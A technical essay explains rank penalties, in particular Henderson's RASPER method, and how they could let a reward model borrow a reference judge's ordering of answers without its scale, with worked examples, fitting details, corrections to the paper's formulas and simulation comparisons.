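# Rank penalties: pulling a reward model or judge toward a reference's ordering without its scale

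## Orderings, scales and calibration

A rank penalty is a term added to a model's training loss that grows as the model's ordering of a set of items departs from that of an outside reference. The model still learns from its own data, and the penalty affects only which items it scores above which others. *Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* (Henderson, 2026) develops such a penalty for medical risk models, on the premise that rankings often carry over to a new setting better than risk scores do. A similar penalty could be useful in language-model training, because developers rely on models that score answers, and two such models seldom share a scale.

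These scoring models come in two main forms. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is used to train a language model. A learned judge is itself a language model, trained or prompted to rate answers (often out of ten) or to pick the better of two. The language model trained on these scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts probability toward the answers that score well.

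### Five answers, two sets of scores

Suppose a developer is training a reward model and trusts an existing judge. The reward model is the fitted model and the judge is the reference. Both score the same five answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Judge's score (out of 10) | Reward model's score | Judge's rank | Reward model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8.7 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
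| C | 8.6 | -0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 8.5 | -0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2.0 | -2.5 | 5 | 5 |

Arithmetic across the two columns of scores produces meaningless numbers. Subtracting the rewards from the judge's scores gives 8.7, 7.6, 8.9, 8.7 and 4.5, so the two models seem closest on answer E. Adding 8 to every reward has no effect on how well the reward model fits its training data, but it changes the differences to 0.7, -0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and -3.5, and the models now seem furthest apart on E.

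Averaging the two scores works no better, because the winner depends on the judge's arbitrary choice of units. When the judge rates out of 10, B wins by 4.9 to 4.75. If the judge had rated out of 100, with the same opinion of every answer, A would win by 45.7 to 44.05.

The two rank columns survive all of this, and they permit a comparison. Five answers make ten pairs. The judge and the reward model put eight of those pairs in the same order, which makes them concordant, and they disagree on two: A against B, and C against D. Kendall's tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones:

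$$\tau = \frac{8}{10} - \frac{2}{10} = 0.6$$

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on the ranks instead of the scores. Without ties it reduces to a formula in the rank differences $d$, which here are -1, 1, -1, 1 and 0, with squares that add up to 4:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Both measures run from 1 for identical orderings to -1 for reversed ones. Tau falls by the same amount for every discordant pair, while rho falls in proportion to the number of places between the two answers in the reference's ranking, so an answer that lands far from its place lowers rho more. A reward model that orders the answers B, C, A, D, E also has two discordant pairs, A against B and A against C, so its tau is again 0.6. But A has now dropped two places, the squared differences add up to 6, and rho falls to 0.7.

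Neither measure accounts for the gaps between scores. The judge scored A 0.4 points above B and C only 0.1 above D, but each reversal counts as one discordant pair of neighbours. The drop of 6.5 points from D to E, surely the most important difference in the judge's scores, counts as one place.

### Where a reward model's numbers come from

Developers usually fit reward models to pairwise choices: a rater looks at two answers to a prompt and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ gives

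$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the raters' choices.

Only score differences enter this formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. When both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt $x$, a term $c(x)$ added to both scores cancels:

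$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Same-prompt comparisons therefore don't establish that a reward of 1.1 on one prompt is better than a reward of 0.4 on another. Raters would have to compare answers across prompts to determine how the constants differ between prompts.

The size of a difference does carry information, since it indicates how certain the preference is. In the example, the reward model scores B above A by 0.7, which the formula converts to a 67% chance that a rater picks B. It scores D above C by 0.1, or 52%, and B above E by 3.6, or 97%. Tau counts the two discordant pairs equally, although the reward model's preference for B over A is stronger than its preference for D over C.

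Nobody fitted the judge's scores to choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, so it would be a mistake to use that formula to convert them into preference probabilities. The judge's lead of 0.4 for A over B would become a 60% preference, while the same opinion on a 100-point scale, a lead of 4, would become 98%.

How much comparisons can determine about the size of a reward gap depends on whether the raters make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data determine about a reward, given unlimited amounts of each, in a sequential setting where rewards accumulate over an episode. If raters err in exactly the pattern the Bradley-Terry formula describes, more often when two options are close, then comparisons of whole episodes determine an episode's total reward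 up to an added constant, because the size of the gap can be calculated from the error rate. If raters never err, these comparisons determine only the ordering, since B always beats A whether the gap is 0.7 or 7. Choices between lotteries over episodes determine the total up to an added constant and a positive factor.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the first result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Real preference data are sparse. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) observe that a given answer typically appears in just one comparison, so the error rate for any particular pair cannot be measured directly and the model has to infer gaps from similar pairs. Their analysis also implies that large gaps are the hardest to estimate, because a tiny error in the probability then changes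 the score a lot. A 97% preference corresponds to a gap of about 3.5, and a 99% preference to about 4.6. I would therefore trust a reward model's ordering of B and E much more than its figure of 3.6.

### Ordering, scale and calibration

A model's ordering is its ranking of items by score. Its scale is the units, zero point and spacing of those scores. Calibration is agreement between the scores and the external quantity they are meant to estimate. For example, if a judge that rates answers out of ten is calibrated, the answers it rates 8.5 get about 8.5 from people. If Bradley-Terry score differences are calibrated, raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 67% of the time among pairs with a gap of 0.7.

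A judge can get the ordering, scale or calibration wrong without getting the others wrong. A judge that scores every answer two points too high still orders the answers perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated. If it instead gives every answer the average human rating, it is calibrated in a weak sense but doesn't rank the answers at all.

A single Bradley-Terry score cannot be a calibrated probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that training leaves the score's absolute level free, so a developer who needs a probability, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to release, has to add a separate calibration layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at one point describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is of high quality, but its own derivation shows that a single Bradley-Terry score can't be read that way. The description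 fits the outcome reward model, which the book also covers and which learns from "correct" and "incorrect" labels instead of pairs. In that model, a score of zero means a 50% chance of being correct, and adding a constant to the scores would make the probabilities wrong.

The table below shows what stays the same when a reward model's scores on one prompt change. A monotone transformation, in the last row, is any change to the spacing of the scores that keeps their order.

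| Change to the scores | Ordering, tau and rho | Which gap is larger | Bradley-Terry probabilities | Absolute level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: add a constant | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| Stretch: multiply by a positive number | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| General monotone transformation | kept | lost | lost | lost |

Stretching the rewards keeps their order but changes the model's preference probabilities. Doubling every reward in the example raises B's lead over A to 1.4, and the probability that B is preferred rises from 67% to 80%. A general monotone transformation can distort the rewards more, because it can also change the relative sizes of the gaps. Replacing each reward $r$ with $e^r$ turns the five scores into 1.49, 3.00, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.08, in the same order as before. But the gap between C and E goes from about three times the gap between A and B (2.2 against 0.7) to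 less than half of it (0.66 against 1.51).

Whether this loss matters depends on how the scores are used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only what they call order consistency, meaning that it puts every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward does (a tau of 1), because a monotone transformation may change the preference probabilities without changing which answer is best. The argument is sound for picking the best of several sampled answers. Training a policy on the rewards is more demanding, because the size of the rewards can also affect the result.

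### Ten reward models on one prompt

The mismatch of scales in the five-answer example is mild compared with those between real reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-source reward models from a public leaderboard, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, on the question: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (a word or fragment of text) in its vocabulary as an answer. There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

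Mean scores ranged from -30.4 to 16.6 across the models. Variances ranged from under 0.001 to 12.0, so the largest standard deviation was more than a hundred times the smallest. Averaging the raw scores of the models at those two extremes would in effect use only the one with the larger variance. Scales can differ even between models that share a developer and a base model. Two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had means of -30.4 and -9.3, and variances of 12.0 and 1.0.

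The orderings had more in common. Kendall's tau over the tokens was positive for every pair of models, though Christian and colleagues stress how much the models still differed. One ranked variants of "love" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. A second test in the same paper shows the amount of agreement more clearly. It used a ranking of several thousand people, things and concepts, based on pairwise votes by visitors to a website. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the human ranking it was 0.29, or about 64% of pairs.

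One-word answers are very different from the paragraphs that reward models normally score, and a positive tau is only weak evidence of agreement. The study does establish that raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, while their rankings are comparable and partly agree. The follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), therefore compares models by how they rank words. It also attributes over a quarter of the variance in rank differences among the original ten models to the choice of base model, so rankings are not a neutral measure of human preference either.

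### Taking the ordering and leaving the scale

A developer who wants the reward model to learn from the judge could train it to reproduce the judge's score differences, which is called score matching. In the example, the judge and the reward model already agree that D beats E. The reward model's gap of 2.3 corresponds to a 91% preference for D, and copying the judge's gap of 6.5 would raise that to more than 99.8%. The extra certainty comes from how the judge uses its ten-point scale, not from the preference data.

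A rank penalty would have little or no effect on the pair D and E, and would push the two discordant pairs toward the judge's order. To rank A above B, the reward model must reverse a gap of 0.7, which raises its predicted probability that a rater prefers A from 33% to above 50%. The judge's ordering determines the direction of this change but not its size. Can the model adopt the reference's ordering without its scale, and use its own preference data to determine how large the new gap should be?

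## How the rank penalty is built and fitted

Henderson's method, RASPER (rank-associated penalized regression), uses one objective with separate terms for scale and ordering. An ordinary loss on the model's own data sets the scale, and the rank penalty pulls the ordering toward the reference's. The method uses the reference's scores only to produce a ranking.

### Rank agreement as the whole objective

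The penalty descends from an older method in which rank agreement was the entire objective. Han (1987), in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator*, considered a regression in which an outcome $Y$ tends to rise with a weighted sum of the inputs, $x^\top\beta$, but nobody knows the shape of the relationship. Han's estimator picks the coefficients $\beta$ that put as many pairs as possible in the same order as their outcomes:

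$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_\beta\ \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf 1\{Y_i>Y_j\}\,\mathbf 1\{x_i^\top\beta>x_j^\top\beta\}$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Doubling every coefficient changes none of the comparisons, so ranks can determine the direction of $\beta$, meaning the ratios between its coefficients, but not its scale (Donohue, Gamst and colleagues, 2016, *Regression of ranked responses when raw responses are censored*). Fan, Han and colleagues (2019), in *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions*, apply the usual remedy of fixing one coefficient at 1. An intercept also cancels out of every comparison.

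Orderings reveal the direction of a linear model's weights rather well. Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as in ordinary regression. An ordering of many varied cases therefore contains almost everything in a linear model except its scale and intercept, so a developer who borrows a linear reference's ordering also borrows the relative weights of its inputs.

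A later variant replaces the count of concordant pairs with the sum $\sum_i R(Y_i)\,R(x_i^\top\beta)$, where $R$ denotes a rank. Maximising this sum maximises Spearman's rho, and Donohue and colleagues call the resulting estimator "Spearmax". RASPER's Spearman form uses the same sum but replaces the outcome's ranks with the reference's. The outcomes enter through the ordinary loss, which determines the scale and intercept that Han's estimator leaves undetermined.

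Han's objective is awkward to maximise because it is a step function. A small change in $\beta$ usually leaves every comparison unchanged, and the objective jumps only when a pair flips. Shin and Todorov (2020), in *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, note that gradient methods therefore have no useful gradient and that other searches can stop at a local optimum. They find the exact maximum by making each comparison a 0-or-1 variable and using an integer-programming solver, which is practical only for modest datasets.

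The alternative is to replace the step with a smooth curve, as *Statistical Inference on Transformation Models* (2013) does for Han's estimator. *Linearized Maximum Rank Correlation Estimation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a general version in which any increasing function can replace the step. A straight line gives a closed-form solution, but only if the analyst constrains the size of $\beta$, since otherwise larger coefficients always increase the objective. RASPER uses a logistic curve, which levels off at 0 and 1.

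### From the reference's scores to two sets of ranks

Henderson's own application shows the steps. The internal dataset covers 79 men with advanced prostate cancer who received immunotherapy after chemotherapy, and the outcome is survival time up to 36 months. The reference is a published risk formula for patients on a different drug:

$$f_E = 0.74\,\mathbf 1\{\text{PSA}>30\}+0.49\,\mathbf 1\{\text{visceral spread}\}+0.65\,\mathbf 1\{\text{ECOG}\ge 2\}+0.45\left(2-\min\{2,\tfrac{d}{180}\}\right)$$

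PSA is a protein measured in the blood, ECOG is a scale of how much illness limits daily life, and $d$ is the number of days before the cancer progressed on earlier chemotherapy. A man with a PSA of 50, no visceral spread, an ECOG score of 1 and progression after 90 days gets 1.42. A man with a PSA of 10, cancer in the liver, an ECOG score of 2 and progression after 400 days gets 1.14. These numbers are logarithms of relative death rates, so they can't serve as predictions of survival time for a new treatment, but they do imply that the first man has the worse outlook.

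Each patient's external rank $r_i$ is the number of patients, including himself, whose scores are no higher than his. If there are no ties, the ranks run from 1 to $n$. Since this formula measures risk and the fitted model predicts survival, the analyst reverses the sign of the scores before ranking.

The fitted model gives each patient a score $s_i=\beta_0+x_i^\top\beta$. Its ranks have the same form, a count of comparisons:

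$$\psi_i=\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbf 1\{s_i\ge s_j\}$$

To give the penalty a slope, Henderson replaces each comparison with a logistic curve of width $\nu$:

$$\psi_i^\nu=\sum_{j=1}^n g_\nu(s_i-s_j),\qquad g_\nu(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\nu}}$$

A lead of one smoothing width counts as 0.73 of a win, and a lead of three widths counts as 0.95. In the five-answer example, the reward model's scores for C and D were -0.3 and -0.2, which gave them ranks of 2 and 3 counted from the bottom. With a smoothing width of 0.2, their smoothed ranks are 1.91 and 2.17. They are nearly tied, and a small change in either score now changes both ranks slightly. (Each item also scores half a win against itself, so clearly separated answers would have 1.5 and 2.5.)

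### Covariates missing from the reference

The 79 patients' records also include tumour genetics, which the published formula doesn't use. Two men with the same PSA, spread, ECOG score and chemotherapy history tie in the external ranking, however different their tumours are. The genetic data may justify separating them in the fitted model. They may also justify placing a man with a favourable mutation above someone the formula ranks higher, which the penalty would count as a disagreement.

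Henderson's "marginalized" ranks are meant for this situation. They replace each patient's new covariates with random draws from the distribution of those covariates among patients with the same conventional ones. With $S$ draws, the smoothed comparison becomes

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S g_\nu\big((x_i^{(s)}-x_j^{(s)})^\top\beta\big)$$

where $x_i^{(s)}$ combines the patient's real conventional covariates with the $s$-th draw of the new ones. The penalty then concerns where a typical patient with this PSA and this history stands, which is all the formula has information about.

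The more complex version requires an extra model of how the new covariates depend on the conventional ones. In the simulations, Henderson used a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the conventional covariates. The two versions mostly gave similar results, which Henderson attributes to a patient's actual covariates already being one draw from that distribution. With a modest number of new covariates, the simpler version seems a reasonable default.

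### The objective

RASPER chooses the intercept and coefficients that minimise

$$\ell(\beta_0,\beta)=L(\beta_0,\beta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2-\lambda\log D(\beta)$$

$L$ is the loss on the internal data, for example half the sum of squared errors for a continuous outcome or the logistic loss for a yes-or-no outcome. The $\alpha$ term is ordinary ridge shrinkage, which discourages large coefficients. $D$ measures agreement between the two sets of ranks, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

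The Spearman form of $D$ multiplies the two ranks of each case and adds up the products:

$$D_S=\frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i^\nu\, r_i$$

If the reference ranks $i$ above $j$, the two comparisons between them contribute $r_i g+r_j(1-g)=r_j+(r_i-r_j)\,g$ to the sum of rank products, where $g=g_\nu(s_i-s_j)$. A pair therefore counts in proportion to $r_i-r_j$, as it does in rho. In the five-answer example, the sum with hard ranks is 53, compared with 55 for perfect agreement, because each of the two reversed pairs is one place apart in the reference and lowers the sum by one.

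The Kendall form gives every pair the same weight:

$$D_K=\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\frac{2\cdot\mathbf 1\{r_i>r_j\}-1}{n(n-1)}\;g_\nu(s_i-s_j)$$

In Henderson's paper, "Kendall's tau" refers to $\kappa$, the share of concordant pairs, which runs from 0 to 1. The usual tau is $2\kappa-1$. In the five-answer example, $\kappa$ between the judge and the reward model is 0.8, so the usual tau is 0.6.

### How much disagreement can cost

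The Spearman penalty has a ceiling. With hard ranks and no ties, the sum $\sum\psi_i r_i$ is largest when the orderings match and smallest when one reverses the other:

$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i r_i\ \le\ \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}$$

The ratio of the two ends is $(2n+1)/(n+2)$, which is always below 2. The penalty for complete reversal therefore exceeds the penalty for complete agreement by less than $\lambda\log 2$, or about $0.69\lambda$. The difference is $0.45\lambda$ for five items and $0.67\lambda$ for 79. Smoothing changes the ratio to at most $(4n-1)/(2n+1)$, which is also below 2.

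This limits how far the reference can pull the model from its own data. Suppose $\hat\beta$ is a penalised fit and $\hat\beta_{\text{loc}}$ is the fit with $\lambda=0$. If $\hat\beta$ has the lower penalised objective, then

$$L_\alpha(\hat\beta)-L_\alpha(\hat\beta_{\text{loc}})\ \le\ \lambda\log\frac{D_S(\hat\beta)}{D_S(\hat\beta_{\text{loc}})}\ <\ 0.69\,\lambda$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the loss on the internal data with the ridge term included. If $L$ is a negative log-likelihood, a penalty weight of 1 lets the reference's whole ordering outweigh at most a factor of two in likelihood. A weight of 10 raises that to a factor of about 1,000.

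The ceiling stays the same as the dataset grows, whereas $L$ is a sum over cases. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore has less influence as internal data accumulate, which is appropriate for borrowed information. A value of $\lambda$ can be interpreted only relative to the loss it is used with. For the prostate data, Henderson plots results for weights from $e^{10}$ to $e^{17}$, or roughly 22,000 to 24 million. These weights are large because the loss is a sum of squared errors in survival time, apparently in days, so a single prediction that misses by 300 days adds 90,000.

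### Fitting by repeated least squares

The penalised objective is not convex, so it can have several separate low points. Henderson fits it with a majorize-minimize (MM) algorithm. At the current coefficients $\beta^{(t)}$, the algorithm constructs a simpler function $h$ that touches the objective there and lies on or above it everywhere else. It then moves to the minimum of $h$ and repeats. The objective cannot rise, for a reason that *MM Algorithms for Geometric and Signomial Programming* (2010) sets out in one line:

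$$\ell(\beta^{(t+1)})\le h(\beta^{(t+1)}\mid\beta^{(t)})\le h(\beta^{(t)}\mid\beta^{(t)})=\ell(\beta^{(t)})$$

A suitable $h$ follows from two inequalities. The agreement measure is $D=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,g_\nu(s_i-s_j)$, where the fixed weights $w_{ij}$ depend only on the reference's ranking. Let $V_{ij}$ be the share of the current total that comes from comparison $(i,j)$. Gibbs' inequality bounds $\log D$ by a sum of separate logarithms, weighted by these shares. Each logarithm is a logistic loss in the score gap, and a known inequality bounds this loss from above by a parabola that touches it at the current gap.

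What remains for each comparison, apart from constants, is a squared error:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,V_{ij}\,c_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-t_{ij})^2,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\tanh(\xi_{ij}/2)}{2\,\xi_{ij}},\qquad t_{ij}=\frac{1}{2c_{ij}}$$

Here $u_{ij}=(s_i-s_j)/\nu$ is the new score gap, measured in smoothing widths, and $\xi_{ij}$ is the current gap in the same units. Each step in effect adds one artificial observation per comparison, with $t_{ij}$ as the target for the gap. A tied pair gets a target of 2 widths. A pair that is already 5 widths apart in the right order gets a target of 5.07, so the penalty leaves it almost where it is. A pair that is 3 widths apart in the wrong order gets a target of 3.31 in the right order.

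When $L$ is half the sum of squared errors, the whole of $h$ is quadratic, and its minimum is the solution of a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\beta^{(t+1)}=\left(X^\top X+\alpha I+\lambda A^\top V C A\right)^{-1}\left(X^\top(Y-\beta_0\mathbf 1)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}A^\top V\mathbf 1\right)$$

The rows of $A$ are the differences $(x_i-x_j)/\nu$, and $V$ and $C$ are diagonal matrices that hold the values $V_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$. The algorithm recomputes $V$ and $C$ after every step. The update above is derived directly from the two inequalities because signs and constant factors differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. $A$ has $n^2$ rows, or 6,241 for the 79 patients and 100 million for 10,000 cases.

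The objective can fall at every step without reaching its lowest point. *An Introduction to MM Algorithms for Machine Learning and Statistical* (2016) notes that if an MM algorithm converges, its limit is only guaranteed to be a stationary point, which may not even be a local minimum. This matters in practice because the logistic curve is almost flat far from zero. A pair that is ten smoothing widths apart in the wrong order hardly affects the penalty's slope, so the algorithm can stop with that pair still reversed.

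Henderson's remedy is to start from $\hat\beta_{\text{loc}}$, the fit that ignores the reference, so the final objective is at least as good as it was at that fit. Rank agreement cannot fall either, because the loss on the internal data starts at its minimum and only the penalty can improve. It would also be sensible to run the algorithm from several other starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective.

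### The sign problem in the Kendall form

The argument above requires $D$ to be positive and the weights $w_{ij}$ to be non-negative. The Spearman weights, $r_i/4n^2$, are non-negative. The Kendall weights, as printed, are $+1/n(n-1)$ when the reference ranks $i$ above $j$ and $-1/n(n-1)$ otherwise, so some are negative.

The negative weights come from a constant that Henderson drops. Without ties, the share of concordant pairs equals one half plus a double sum over comparisons, and $D_K$ is the smoothed version of that double sum alone. Leaving out a constant would be harmless if the aim were simply to maximise $D_K$, but inside a logarithm it matters. Let $\tilde\kappa$ be the smoothed share of concordant pairs. Then

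$$D_K=\tilde\kappa-\frac{n}{2(n-1)}$$

The extra amount beyond one half comes from comparing each case with itself. $D_K$ is therefore negative when discordant pairs dominate, and also when concordant pairs lead only slightly. With 79 cases, the threshold is $\tilde\kappa = 0.506$, below which $\log D_K$ is undefined. If all the coefficients are zero, every comparison equals one half, so $D_K$ is again negative.

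The paper's claim that every version of $D$ lies between 0 and 1 is wrong for the Kendall and Spearman forms. The Spearman error is harmless. $D_S$ exceeds 1 for any ordering once there are more than about 20 cases, but rescaling it only adds a constant to the objective. For the Kendall form, the algorithm's proof also fails. It applies Gibbs' inequality, which requires shares that behave like probabilities, but some Kendall shares are negative. It also takes the logarithm of each $w_{ij}$, which requires $w_{ij}$ to be positive. The guarantee that the objective never worsens therefore doesn't cover the Kendall form as printed, even where $D_K$ is positive.

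A small change repairs both faults. Summing only over pairs in the order the reference gives them yields

$$D_K^{+}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{(i,j):\,r_i>r_j} g_\nu(s_i-s_j)$$

This is $\tilde\kappa$ itself. It always lies between 0 and 1, all of its weights are non-negative, and the MM argument holds without alteration.

The three versions penalise disagreement very differently. The table gives the penalty relative to perfect agreement, in multiples of $\lambda$, for a large dataset with hard comparisons. The first column is rho for the Spearman form and the usual tau for the Kendall forms.

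| Rank correlation | Spearman form | Kendall form as printed | Kendall form, reference-ordered pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.29 | unbounded | 0.69 |
| -0.5 | 0.47 | undefined | 1.39 |
| -1 | 0.69 | undefined | unbounded |

Unlike the Spearman form, the repaired Kendall form has no ceiling, so a large $\lambda$ can force the model away from an ordering that its own data support. A developer who is unsure of the reference has some reason to prefer the Spearman form.

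It is unclear how much the sign problem affected Henderson's results. On the prostate data, the fit has a tau of about 0.45 with the reference even when the penalty is negligible, so the printed formula is defined there. But the first simulation includes two settings in which the true internal and external models have a rank correlation of only 0.07 or 0.08, and the paper reports Kendall results for both. In any run that started with mostly discordant pairs, the printed objective would have been undefined, and we can't tell from the formula alone what the software computed.

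### Choosing the smoothing width and the penalty weight

Henderson standardises the covariates to mean 0 and variance 1, then sets the smoothing width to a default of $\nu=0.1\,\lVert\hat\beta_{\text{MLE}}\rVert$, where $\hat\beta_{\text{MLE}}$ is the coefficient vector from an unpenalised fit. The stated aim is for the curve to be within 0.01 of a hard comparison once the score gap reaches $0.25\,\lVert\hat\beta_{\text{MLE}}\rVert$. The default misses this target, because the logistic curve at that gap equals $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or 0.92. Reaching 0.99 would take a width of about $0.054\,\lVert\hat\beta_{\text{MLE}}\rVert$.

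The comparisons are thus about twice as soft as intended. If the covariates are independent and normally distributed, the smoothed comparison differs from the hard one by more than 0.01 for roughly a quarter of all pairs. This probably does little harm, since the penalty has a useful slope for those pairs.

Henderson chooses $\lambda$ and the ridge weight $\alpha$ together from a logarithmically spaced grid, with zero added for each. The main criterion is leave-one-out cross-validation. For every combination, the procedure removes each of the $n$ cases in turn, fits the model to the others, and records the loss on the removed case. With ten values of each weight and 79 patients, that takes 7,900 fits.

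The recorded loss contains neither the ridge term nor the rank penalty, so agreement with the reference does not by itself lower it. A positive $\lambda$ is selected only if it improves predictions of the internal outcomes. The grid includes zero, so the procedure can also discard the reference.

In a small dataset, the winning combination may depend heavily on a few cases. Henderson therefore also offers a version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds twice the model's effective degrees of freedom to twice its loss. The degrees of freedom measure how freely the fitted values can follow the data. Taking a single step of the algorithm from $\beta=0$ gives

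$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda,\alpha)=\operatorname{tr}\left\{\left(X^\top X+\alpha I+\frac{\lambda}{4}A^\top V_0A\right)^{-1}X^\top X\right\}$$

where $V_0$ holds the shares $V_{ij}$ at that starting point. The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda/4$, but its own update formula implies a plus. Only the plus makes sense for the Spearman form, because a stronger penalty should leave the model less freedom. The printed Kendall weights cause a different fault. At $\beta=0$ the two directions of every untied pair cancel, so without ties the degrees of freedom don't depend on $\lambda$ at all.

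Henderson's first simulation compares the two criteria for the Spearman form in eleven settings, and cross-validation gives lower prediction error in all of them.

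## When borrowing an ordering beats borrowing scores

Borrowing only the reference's ordering protects the fitted model from a misleading scale, but it discards useful information when the scale is right. Henderson's simulations measure both effects by comparing RASPER with methods that borrow more from the reference and methods that borrow nothing.

### The rival methods

Three of the four rivals are least squares with a shrinkage term. Ridge regression ignores the reference and pulls the coefficients $\beta$ toward zero. Distance transfer pulls them toward the reference's own coefficients, $\beta_E$. Angle transfer, which Gu, Han and Duan introduced in *Robust angle-based transfer learning in high dimensions* (2022), pulls them toward a rescaled copy of $\beta_E$. Apart from constants, the three penalties are

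$$\text{ridge: }\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert^2\qquad\text{distance: }\alpha\lVert\beta-\beta_E\rVert^2\qquad\text{angle: }\alpha\lVert\beta-c\,\beta_E\rVert^2$$

The analyst tunes the factor $c$ on the internal data, so angle transfer borrows the ratios between the reference's coefficients but not their overall size. Setting $c=0$ gives ridge regression, and $c=1$ gives distance transfer. The fourth comparison method, stacking, adds the reference's ranks to the covariates and fits the model by ordinary least squares.

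Distance transfer should beat ridge roughly when the true coefficients lie closer to $\beta_E$ than to zero. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two coefficient vectors, this means

$$\lVert\beta_E\rVert<2\cos\theta\,\lVert\beta\rVert$$

A reference that points in exactly the right direction can be almost twice as large as the true coefficient vector and still help. If the cosine between the two is 0.5, the reference has to be smaller than the true vector to help. The simulations by Gu and colleagues fit this rule: when the reference's coefficients were typically twice the size of the true ones, distance transfer did worse than ridge at every correlation they tried, from 0.3 to 0.95.

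### Linear references

In Henderson's first simulation, the true model and the reference are both weighted sums of the same five covariates. The eleven settings vary both the rank correlation between the two and the average squared distance between their predictions. The error is the mean squared difference between the fitted and true mean outcomes on new cases, divided by the same quantity for ordinary least squares. A value below 1 is an improvement on least squares.

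| Setting | Rank correlation | Squared distance | Ridge | Distance transfer | Angle transfer | RASPER, Spearman | RASPER, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 8.3 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 10.2 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.07 | 15.9 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Comparing setting 3 with setting 2 shows the effect of scale most clearly. Setting 2 has nearly the same rank correlation (0.84) but a squared distance of only 2.1. Distance transfer was the best method in setting 2, with an error of 0.58, but in setting 3 its error was 0.90, worse than using no reference. RASPER's error fell from 0.68–0.72 in setting 2 to 0.61–0.63 in setting 3.

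Angle transfer did best in setting 3, where the reference's direction was nearly right and scaling it by one well-chosen factor could correct most of the remaining error. In setting 5 the direction was less accurate, and angle transfer did worse than ridge, while both forms of RASPER still did better than ridge. A likely reason is that angle transfer's penalty keeps growing as the coefficients move away from the rescaled reference, whereas the Spearman penalty has a maximum.

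When the reference was nearly useless, RASPER did only slightly worse than ridge. Ridge had the lowest error in all four settings with rank correlations below 0.3, but the Spearman form's error was never more than 0.02 higher. Angle transfer's error was up to 0.12 higher, even though it could have matched ridge by setting $c$ to zero. Gu and colleagues prove that angle transfer with ideal tuning is never worse than ridge, but a small dataset may not be enough to find that tuning. Henderson doesn't describe how the rivals' weights were tuned, so some of RASPER's advantage could come from better tuning.

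The Kendall form had lower error than the Spearman form in the three settings with rank correlations above 0.8, and higher error in the other eight. This is consistent with the Kendall form penalizing disagreement more heavily. But the Kendall results at low rank correlations are hard to interpret because the printed formula has a sign problem.

Stacking was worse than least squares in every setting, with errors from 1.24 to 1.40. The true model is linear in the covariates, so the reference's ranks only add a sixth coefficient to estimate. Stacking also gets none of the shrinkage that helps the other methods, which makes this a weak test of the idea.

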